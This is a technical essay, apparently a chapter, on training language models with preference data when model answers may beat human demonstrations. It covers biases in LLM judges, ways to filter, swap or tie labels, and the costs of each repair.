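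Mistakes like GPT-4's in formal Polish are probably more common in languages with less text. But people don't always do better than models when a task requires local knowledge. In OpenAI's 2026 comparison, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than their colleagues to adapt advice to the local healthcare system.

Any such list will go out of date, probably with many items doing so at around the same time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how models handled over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If the same holds for comparisons with people, labels that rank human answers above model answers will become less reliable across most kinds of writing at once, and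 no single result will show when a developer should stop using them.

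## Whether a judge can tell which answer is better

Showing that a model writes better than its demonstrators requires a judge, and so does correcting the labels on pairs that rank the human answer above the model's. Language-model judges, usually the cheapest option for open-ended answers, tend to choose model-written text more often than people do. They are sometimes right to, because the model's text is sometimes better. But their errors mostly favor the model, so judging more pairs doesn't average them out.

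### Kinds of judge

Developers use four kinds of judge:

- People read two answers and pick one.
- A reward model scores each answer, and the higher score wins.
- A prompted language model reads both answers, along with instructions on what to look for, and names the better one.
- A program runs code against tests, compares a final answer with an answer key or checks a formal proof.

A program that judges answers gives the same result no matter who wrote them, but it checks only what its makers specified. Tests can miss a bug, and no program can settle which of two emails is better.

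Reward models and prompted models can judge emails, but they make many mistakes on hard pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on RewardBench, an older benchmark, and 59.8% on JudgeBench, which uses harder pairs. One of their reward models, with eight billion parameters, scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. Among open reward models, raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve results on other benchmarks. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will judge a developer's own pairs well.

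Simple agreement rates can also flatter a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model judges on about 541,000 judgments and warn that the usual measure, the share of verdicts that match the reference, ignores agreement by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose experts prefer the model's answer in 90% of pairs. A judge that always picks the model agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero, because it can't recognize any of the better human answers.

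### What people can judge

In the InstructGPT and Reddit summary projects, human labelers agreed on about 73% of pairs. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some depends on who is judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* first compared human passages with ones that models wrote from instructions and examples alone, without fine-tuning on an author's books. Readers with MFA training preferred the human passages for writing quality by about eight to one, while college-educated general readers preferred the AI passages.

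The choice of rater also matters for accuracy. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that answers rephrased by language models earned nearly the maximum ratings for patient trust, but on one of its two datasets, experts rated no model above physicians for accuracy. Patients usually can't check the medical content, so they have to rely on tone and clarity.

Experts face the same problem when an answer goes beyond what they know. They may accept a fluently written mistake, or reject a correct claim because it is unfamiliar. Raters can miss even a simple mistake, like the InstructGPT contractor's wrong figure, if they don't check it against the source.

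Liu and colleagues addressed this by requiring their annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. Annotators could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves.

Length may influence experts too. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated a 290-word AI answer and a 55-word human answer to the same question. The AI answer received median ratings of 5 for comprehensiveness and 3 for accuracy, while the human answer received 2 for both. The difference in comprehensiveness may be fair, since a longer answer can cover more. One pair of answers is not enough to tell whether length also raised the accuracy rating.

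An expert's qualifications don't guarantee careful work. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had three physicians review medical answers, but discarded one physician's reviews of a set of 90 answers. This physician had called 87.8% of that set unsafe, compared with 5.8% of another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the answers. The problem was visible partly because the other two physicians had reviewed the same answers.

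### The preference for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions were advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. The models had to recommend a product, paper or film rather than say which text was better. People also chose between the same pairs, without knowing who had written each description.

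| Descriptions | Model that wrote the alternative | People chose the model's version | Language models chose the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people and language models is large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of description, so the human figures are rough. The language models used as judges are also old.

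*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for fiction. People rated human and model stories on 11 qualities, and the ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in the models' favor. A language-model judge, which wasn't told who wrote the stories, gave every model-written story a perfect score for several qualities, including originality and creativity.

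A preference for machine text isn't always a bias. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had reworked, especially for clarity. The evidence of bias in the other two studies is the gap between the judge's preferences and people's. That gap shows bias only if people are right, because a judge that detected real merits people overlooked would also disagree with them.

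### The preference for a model's own text

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favor its own text or text like it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles and compare their own summaries with ones written by the other models and by people. All three favored their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

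The models' preference for their own summaries over human ones may be partly correct, because the human summaries came from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, the same datasets whose references did badly in the earlier comparison with freelance writers and InstructGPT. The results between models are better evidence of bias. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 over GPT-4's, the scores can't both be right, because they should add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 1, which show that the models disagree in their own favor but not which one is wrong.

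Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, use a measure that avoids comparing answers of different quality. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in shuffled order and without names. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the seven other judges:

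$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from other judges} - \text{rank from its own author}$$

A positive value means the author placed the answer closer to first. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models had a positive value. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 2.94 places, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest, at 0.32.

The measure understates bias in the strongest models. Claude Opus 5's value of 0.97 looks moderate, but the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its value could not have been much above 1 even if it had ranked itself first every time. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' own, so a model judging its own answer could sometimes be right when the other judges are wrong.

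Naming the models reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to features of the text. Familiarity may be one of those features. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges favor text with low perplexity, and the human answers in the experiments by Ren and colleagues did not have low perplexity. If judges favor familiar text, they would tend to rate human answers lower even when a different model wrote the alternative.

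### Separating bias from a correct preference

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where answers can be checked against an answer key or a set of tests. When a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters preferred its own solution to a math problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time.

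When the same model's own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer in 86% of the math pairs and 73% of the general knowledge pairs. Larger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were generally more likely to prefer their own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of this self-preference isn't favoritism. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measured how much less likely the judge was to choose it. Across repeats of four earlier studies, about 90% of the measured self-preference remained after this swap.

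The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 54% probability of choosing a wrong math answer when the answer was its own, and about 34% when it was another model's. A small Llama model was slightly more likely to choose another model's wrong answer than its own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that apparent self-preference disappeared after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

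These corrections compare models with other models, so they don't account for the gap between how language models and people judge human text. They also matter less to a developer than to someone studying self-preference, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the judge favored its own text or couldn't solve the problem.

### Length and formatting

*The Unreliable Judges* compared six language-model judges with 71 human experts. It reports that the models' scores rose with an answer's length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores didn't. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, long answers kept their high scores but short ones did not.

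This test is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and rank, because longer answers can be better. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, but it may also have been more complete. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, from the Skywork series.

Many human demonstrations are at a disadvantage because they are shorter. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones. In Laurito's study, the models' abstracts were initially two to three times as long as the human ones.

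The effect of formatting is harder to isolate, because answers with headings and bullet points are often also longer. The AI answer that the physiotherapists preferred was longer and more elaborately structured. A cleaner test would give judges the same words with and without formatting.

### What the safeguards correct

A judge from another model family avoids grading its own family's answers, but it can still prefer machine text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of their study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose products with GPT-4's descriptions over those with human descriptions 88% of the time. Llama 3, from a different company, chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time. Such a judge will also make mistakes on problems it can't solve.

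Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals any preference for the first or second position. In Panickssery's study, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order was swapped, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Chen, Wei and colleagues count such reversals as ties. Averaging the two orders instead can hide a bias. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer in 80% of comparisons and picks the model's answer in 90% of the rest. Across both orders, it will pick the model's answer 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

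Reversed verdicts can also mislead researchers. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model. When the order changed, the verdicts shifted towards the model's summary far more often than towards the human one, which the researchers interpret as bias towards model text. But a judge that reverses its verdict has picked the same position twice, so it has chosen each summary once. A simple preference for the first position could produce the same pattern. In their comparison with experts, which is more informative, replacing the experts with language models changed the winner in 41.7% of pairs.

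Controlling for length works best before judging, for instance by asking the model to match the length of the human answer, as Laurito and colleagues did for abstracts. A developer can also adjust the results for length afterwards, but this may penalize answers that are longer because they contain something useful.

Panels of several judges help mainly with random errors. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges often give the same answer different scores in different runs. Averaging reduces that variation but can't remove a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about both panels and swapping the order of the answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which combining five judges only slightly improved their agreement with clinicians.

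Detailed instructions and written reasoning have had mixed results in reducing judges' preference for their own answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the average self-preference was 1.22 places with scoring criteria and 1.26 without them. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter comparison, found that reasoning first helped some judges but made some Qwen models worse.

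Giving the judge reference facts or a correct solution addresses a different weakness, its lack of knowledge. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that solved more problems also judged them more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. This is only indirect evidence that a reference answer would help a weaker judge. For open-ended prompts, the human demonstration can't serve as the reference, because the judge is supposed to assess its quality.

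The most direct safeguard is to have experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts. In the study that discarded one physician's work, the main language-model judge and a second judge, Claude Sonnet, gave different verdicts on whether many answers were safe. The two remaining physicians agreed with Sonnet's verdict in all 46 disputed cases that they could assess. In a separate check, the main judge flagged all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but also nearly half of the safe ones.

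*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave specialists and language models the same pairs of answers. The specialists and models mostly agreed on which AI tool was best but not on how the others ranked, and GPT-5.5's ratings were negatively correlated with the specialists'. Comparing only their choices of top tool would not have revealed this.

Experts don't need to review every pair. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) sent people mainly the pairs that a language model had probably mislabeled, and matched the quality of full human labeling with 6% to 7% as many human labels. But a sample of suspicious pairs can't show how often the judge is wrong overall, so a developer also needs a random sample.

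### When the errors favor the model

Let $h$ be the share of pairs in which the human answer is better. Suppose the judge wrongly picks the model's answer in a share $a$ of those pairs, and wrongly picks the human answer in a share $b$ of the others. Ignoring ties, the human win rate that the judge reports is

$$w = h(1-a) + (1-h)b$$

The table compares two judges that are equally accurate when the human and model answers are evenly matched.

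| | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the human answer is better ($a$) | 20% | 40% |
| Errors when the model's answer is better ($b$) | 20% | 0% |
| Reported human win rate if the true rate is 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Reported human win rate if the true rate is 80% | 68% | 48% |

In the last row, the human answer is better in four out of five pairs, but the biased judge picks the model's answer slightly more often. Judging more pairs would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

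If experts check enough pairs to estimate $a$ and $b$, a developer can recover the true rate:

$$h = \frac{w-b}{1-a-b}$$

For the biased judge, this gives 0.48/0.6, or 80%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the wrong labels, so they would still be in the training data.

In the Dolly audit, GPT-4 preferred the human answer in only 17% of the pairs that had a winner. The same formula gives the bias needed to explain that result if the human answer was actually better in half of those pairs. Assuming GPT-4 never erred in the human writers' favor, it must have chosen ChatGPT's answer in about two-thirds of the pairs where the human answer was better.

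In Laurito's data, if people's choices are correct and the judges' errors all favored GPT-4's text, the judges missed 83% of the better human descriptions for products, 44% for papers and 29% for films. Only the product figure is high enough to overturn the Dolly result. So ChatGPT's answers were probably better than Dolly's overall, but by less than GPT-4's verdicts suggest.

One-sided errors also affect what a model learns from relabeled pairs. Random errors favor long and short answers, and human and machine phrasing, about equally often, so their effects on style largely cancel. If the judge favors long, familiar text, its errors repeatedly reward those features, so training makes the model's answers longer and closer to the text the judge prefers. Panickssery and colleagues warn that the bias can grow when a model trains on its own verdicts.

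## Filtering, reversing and tying pairs of human and model answers

When a dataset labels every human answer as better than the model's, a developer can use a judge to improve it by dropping doubtful pairs, swapping the labels where the model's answer looks better, or recording ties. Swapping helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the original labels. Dropping pairs works with a weaker judge, but it wastes demonstrations and leaves many wrong labels once the model's answers are usually better.

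### Copying a demonstration only where it beats the agent

Robotics researchers faced this problem before language model researchers did. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and stack objects, using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. Many were clumsy, and in the sliding task only 7 of the 100 succeeded.

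Two networks learned together. The *actor* chose the arm's actions, and the *critic* estimated $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. An extra loss made the actor copy the demonstrations, but this loss kept pulling the actor back and stopped it from getting much better than the demonstrator. Nair and colleagues therefore applied it only where the critic rated the demonstrator's action $a_i$ above the actor's own choice $\pi(s_i)$:

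$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} = \sum_i \big\| \pi(s_i) - a_i \big\|^2 \; \mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

The last factor, the *Q-filter*, is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As the actor improves, fewer demonstrated actions pass the filter, so the actor copies less without anyone setting a schedule. The filter applies to each action separately, so the actor can copy the good parts of a failed demonstration.

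The full method stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for imitation alone. Without the Q-filter, it learned this task more slowly. With more blocks, the filter's effect was mixed, perhaps because the arm then earned a reward for each block it placed and relied less on the demonstrations. Removing the copying loss altogether did more harm. Learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long, and the arm never completed the longer tasks. So copying at least some of the flawed demonstrations helped.

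A critic that is still learning filters demonstrations poorly. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every run with a Q-filter did worse than a method that reduced the copying gradually. The paper suggests that the critic's early mistakes and the filter's abrupt switching caused this. *SCAPE* (2021) also warns that the switching can make updates oscillate and keep the actor from settling. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so the agent ignores a demonstrated action only when the critic rates the agent's own action clearly higher.

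The equivalent for a language model is to train on a human-over-model pair only if a judge prefers the demonstration. Using a judge that is already trained avoids the problem of an untrained critic. But the developer has to repeat the comparison whenever the model writes new samples, because a demonstration that was better than the model's earlier answers may be worse than its newer ones.

### Choosing the best of three translations

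In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) relabeled a whole dataset of human translations. They first checked the quality of human translations in FLORES-200, a collection of sentences in many languages. They took 2,009 sentences for each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, and had GPT-4 and ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, translate them. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored every translation against the source sentence, without using the human translation as a reference. The table gives the share of model translations that scored above the human one.

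| Direction | Model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| Out of English | ALMA | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49.1% | 38.1% |

If a developer had trained ALMA to prefer the human translations into English, at most 27% of the labels would have been right by one metric and at most 40% by the other. For translations out of English, most of the labels could have been right. The two metrics must differ on at least a quarter of GPT-4's translations into English.

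The direction of translation may matter because professionals produced FLORES-200 by translating English sentences into the other languages. The English "references" are therefore the original sentences rather than translations. For example, the English reference for a Chinese sentence about a Haitian election council is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." Both models spell out the council's name, which appears in the Chinese.

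To build preference pairs, Xu and colleagues averaged the two metrics' scores for the human, GPT-4 and ALMA versions of each sentence. They used the highest-scoring version as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, and discarded the third. The human version was chosen for 17% of sentences in the German pairs, 20% in Chinese, 24% in Icelandic, 25% in Russian and 27% in Czech. If all three sources had been equally good, the human version would have been chosen about a third of the time.

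Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of three translations also makes the labels more reliable. If the quality of the translations and the errors in the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of one point, the judge orders 75% of random pairs correctly, but nearly 85% of these pairs.

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on about 20,000 such pairs, plus 1,000 that people had labeled, with this loss:

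$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is DPO's loss with the reference policy removed, which saves memory and time. T-SPIN later made the same change. The second term is SFT on the chosen translation, which counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. The next table gives average scores on test sentences from an annual translation competition.

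| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| ALMA before training | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| ALMA, SFT on chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| ALMA, DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| ALMA, new loss | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

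Better labels alone weren't enough to improve ALMA. DPO on the same pairs slightly lowered every average score, while the new loss raised ALMA to about GPT-4's level when translating into English and above it when translating out of English. Some of the gain probably comes from imitating GPT-4, which wrote 35% to 44% of the chosen translations. Leaving out its translations noticeably lowered the scores for translation into English.

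Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to pick the training pairs and grade the results, so the model could have learned to score well on those metrics without translating better. They argue against this on the grounds that DPO and SFT didn't raise the scores much, but a different loss might exploit a metric that those two don't. Their other checks are more convincing. When they used only one metric to pick the pairs, scores on the other rose as well. Four bilingual speakers also compared the model's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from before and after training. They preferred the new version in 37.5% of cases and the old one in 22.2%, and rated the rest equal.

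### Dropping pairs or swapping their labels

Suppose 30% of the pairs are wrongly ordered, and a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time whichever kind of pair it sees. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge agrees with the label | Judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Label right (70%) | 56% | 14% |
| Label wrong (30%) | 6% | 24% |

If the developer uses the judge's verdict for every pair, 20% of the labels are wrong, including 6% where the judge repeats the original label's mistake and 14% where it introduces one. If the developer keeps only the pairs where the judge and the label agree, 62% of the pairs remain, and about 10% of those (6 in 62) are labeled wrongly.

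In general, if a share $p$ of the labels is wrong and the judge errs at a rate $e$, swapping leaves a share $e$ wrong, whatever $p$ was. Dropping leaves

$$\frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

The next table applies both rules with the same judge.

| Wrong at the start | Wrong after swapping | Wrong after dropping | Pairs left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 74% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 62% |
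| 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 20% | 37% | 38% |

If 10% of the labels are wrong at the start, relabeling doubles the error, because more than two-thirds of the labels the judge swaps were right. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many labels are wrong before deciding to swap any, which can be done by having experts check a random sample.

Cleaner data isn't always worth having fewer pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues' result implies that the value of a dataset with random errors is proportional to its size times $(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of wrong labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, 100 pairs are worth 16 clean ones. Swapping raises this to 36, and dropping raises it to 40. If 10% are wrong, the 100 pairs are worth 64 clean ones unchanged, 66 after dropping and only 36 after swapping. In that case, the developer may as well leave them alone.

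Dropping pairs that a judge finds wrongly ordered fails when the model's answers are much better than the human ones. In the earlier example with three possible answers, 57% of the pairs were wrongly ordered, 11% were correctly ordered and the rest were identical. With a perfect judge, dropping the wrong pairs leaves only the 11%, while swapping the answers in them leaves 68%, all correctly ordered. If the judge is right 80% of the time, 56% of the differing pairs that remain after dropping are still in the wrong order.

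### Judges that favor one side

As the previous section explained, judges' errors mostly favor the model's text, and this affects the two repairs differently. The table is again for a case where 30% of the labels are wrong before any repair and the judge is right 80% of the time overall.

| Judge's errors | Pairs left after dropping | Wrong among those left | Wrong among swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
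| Same error rate in both directions | 62% | 10% | 37% |
| All favor the model | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| All favor the human | 90% | 22% | 0% |

If a judge's errors always favor the model, it never prefers a worse human answer, so every pair it leaves in place is correct. But a developer who drops the pairs where the judge prefers the model's answer loses two-sevenths of the good human demonstrations, probably the shorter and less machine-like ones. If the developer swaps the labels instead, 40% of the swaps are mistakes, and each mistake trains the model to prefer its own text to better human text. So with the usual kind of biased judge, dropping pairs is safer than swapping labels, and a developer should swap a label only on stronger evidence.

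The total after relabeling is 20% in all three rows, so the developer needs the judge's error rate in each direction, not just its overall accuracy.

### Reversing labels in practice

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) adds relabeling to SPIN. A stronger model scores the dataset's answer and the trained model's answer, and whichever scores higher becomes the chosen response. In one example, ordinary SPIN would train the model to prefer an UltraChat answer that misunderstands the request and refuses to respond to clothes reviews.

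In Xie's spreadsheet experiment, DPO with checked labels beat SPIN. Both cases involve one small model and a stronger judge, but a developer training one of the strongest models may have no better model to use as a judge.

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of reversal. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources to train their Skywork reward models, kept 26 million after curation and discarded the other 14 million. Two of their own reward models helped sort the pairs. One was trained on labels by language models that were given similar human-labeled pairs as examples, and the other only on pairs that people had verified. Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs that the two reward models contradicted.

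To test the sorting, people judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label.

| Reward models that did the sorting | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained on guided labels | 78% | 79% |
| New model trained on verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
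| Both new models together | 86% | 92% |

Under the $1-2p$ rule, the signal from reversals is only 0.20 for the older models, compared with 0.84 for the two new models. Combining the older models did not improve on the better older model alone, probably because they made many of the same mistakes.

Adding reversed pairs to the training data raised an eight-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. But the gain depended on the human labels used to sort the pairs. In an earlier eight-round stage, the human-guided process scored 79.0 with filtering alone and 83.0 with reversals added. When Liu and colleagues removed the human guidance, the scores were 74.2 and 74.5, and adding reversals made the reward model slightly worse in six of the eight rounds.

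These pairs came from more than 40 public datasets, often with labels from language models, and most did not rank a human answer above a model's. A preference for machine text would therefore not always have biased the sorting in the same direction. The 92% agreement may not hold for reversed human demonstrations, so a developer would need to check a sample before relying on it.

#### Swapping only the clearest errors

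A judge is usually more accurate on some pairs than on others, so a developer can treat them differently. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on the half of the pairs where it is confident and 65% of the time on the rest, which again averages 80%. If 30% of the labels are wrong in both halves, the developer could replace the labels in the confident half with the judge's verdicts and, in the other half, keep only the pairs where the judge and the label agree. This leaves 78% of the pairs, with 10% of them labeled wrong. Dropping every pair where the judge and the label disagree reached the same error rate but kept 62% of the pairs.

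In RLTHF, a method by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, a language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label, and automatically reverses the labels it contradicts most strongly. People label some of the remaining doubtful pairs, and pairs near the boundary are left out of the next round of training.

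The human labels matter here too. Over five rounds on a dataset of chatbot conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% with them, but only to 75.7% without them. A reward model trained on a judge's labels can average out the judge's random errors, but it can't detect the consistent ones.

### Ranking the model's own answers

Another option is to remove the human answer from the pair. verl's *Recipe* (2025) documents a version of SPIN in verl, an open-source training toolkit, that does this. In each round:

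1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A rule or a reward model ranks them, and two of them become the chosen and rejected responses.
3. The model trains on the pair with DPO, and the reference policy can be updated from time to time.

The example trains a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and uses a rule to rank the answers. Its stated aim is to get past the limit that a fixed set of human answers imposes, as Chen and colleagues had proposed for SPIN. The chosen response improves along with the model, and its quality no longer depends on what a person wrote.

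This method keeps SPIN's repeated rounds but drops its assumption that the human answer is always better than the model's. It is closer to reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, and like that approach, it learns little from a prompt when every answer gets the same score. If a model solves a problem half the time and writes two answers, exactly one is right in 50% of cases. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, exactly one is right in only 18% of cases, and the other 82% provide no ranking. Sampling more answers makes a mix of right and wrong more likely, but takes more compute.

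It also discards what the model could have learned from the human answer. If the model never solves a problem, a correct human solution would be the only good answer available. A possible compromise, based on the method for translations, is to rank the demonstration alongside the model's answers and choose it only when it is the best of them.

### Recording a tie

When two answers are about equally good, a developer can tell the model that neither is better, by splitting the DPO loss evenly between the two orders:

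$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where training has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor. A tie therefore keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close to its value under the reference policy. If the pair were dropped instead, training on other pairs could shift that ratio. For example, if training on human-over-model pairs has moved $\Delta$ to 2 in favor of the demonstration's style, the tie pulls it back towards zero.

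Ties work better in losses that use a reference policy than in losses that don't. In the unemployment example, the model's answer started out 5,000 times as probable as the contractor's, and a DPO tie would preserve that ratio. In a loss that compares raw probabilities, the same tie would push the two answers towards equal probability, although nobody had found the model's answer worse.

#### A critic that can call a tie

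Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, build ties into an adversarial game called RARO. One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees this answer and an expert's answer in unlabeled form, and either picks one or declares a tie. Both roles learn by reinforcement learning. On math problems, the rewards are:

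| Critic's verdict | Reward for critic | Reward for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic should call a tie whenever it estimates less than a 55% chance of identifying the expert. At 70%, guessing earns 0.7 on average, which is more than a tie earns. Without the option to call a tie, the critic would have to guess when the policy writes as well as the expert, and the policy would learn from random verdicts. After about 150 training steps, the critic called a tie in roughly 70% of its outputs.

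Cai and colleagues compare RARO with three rounds of DPO in which the expert's answer is always the chosen response. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a set of math problems, for Qwen models of three sizes.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| SFT | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| SFT, then one round of DPO | 29.9% | 33.2% | 36.9% |
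| Two rounds | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| Three rounds | 29.6% | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |

The expert answers in this dataset are correct final answers, so a correct answer from the model can tie with the expert's but not beat it. DPO still treated the model's answer as worse, and all three models were less accurate after DPO than after SFT. RARO's large lead has other causes too, especially that its policy learns to reason before it answers. When Cai and colleagues removed only the tie option, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so this is modest evidence that ties help.

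RARO doesn't solve the problem of demonstrations that are worse than the model's own answers. Its critic is instructed to pick the better answer but rewarded for picking the expert's. If the expert writes plainly and the model writes a better answer in a recognizable style, the critic gets the full reward for rejecting the better answer. Allowing ties helps only when the critic can't tell the two answers apart.

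The experiments also don't include a model that usually beats its demonstrators. On a poetry task with published human poems as demonstrations, GPT-5 judged the best RARO model's poem better than the human one only 25% of the time. That is far above the 5.9% after SFT, but the human poems were still usually the right ones to prefer. To use the tie option with weaker demonstrations, a developer would need to reward the critic for agreeing with checked judgments of quality instead.

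### What the repairs cost

In a worked budget, Liu and colleagues assume that a careful human label costs $0.50, a label from language models with human examples costs $0.05, and automatic curation at scale costs $0.01 per pair. For 100,000 pairs, those prices give the following totals:

| Source of labels | Cost |
|---|---|
| People label every pair | $50,000 |
| Language models label every pair | $5,000 |
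| Language models label every pair and people label 6% again | $8,000 |
| Reward models do most of the work | $1,000 |

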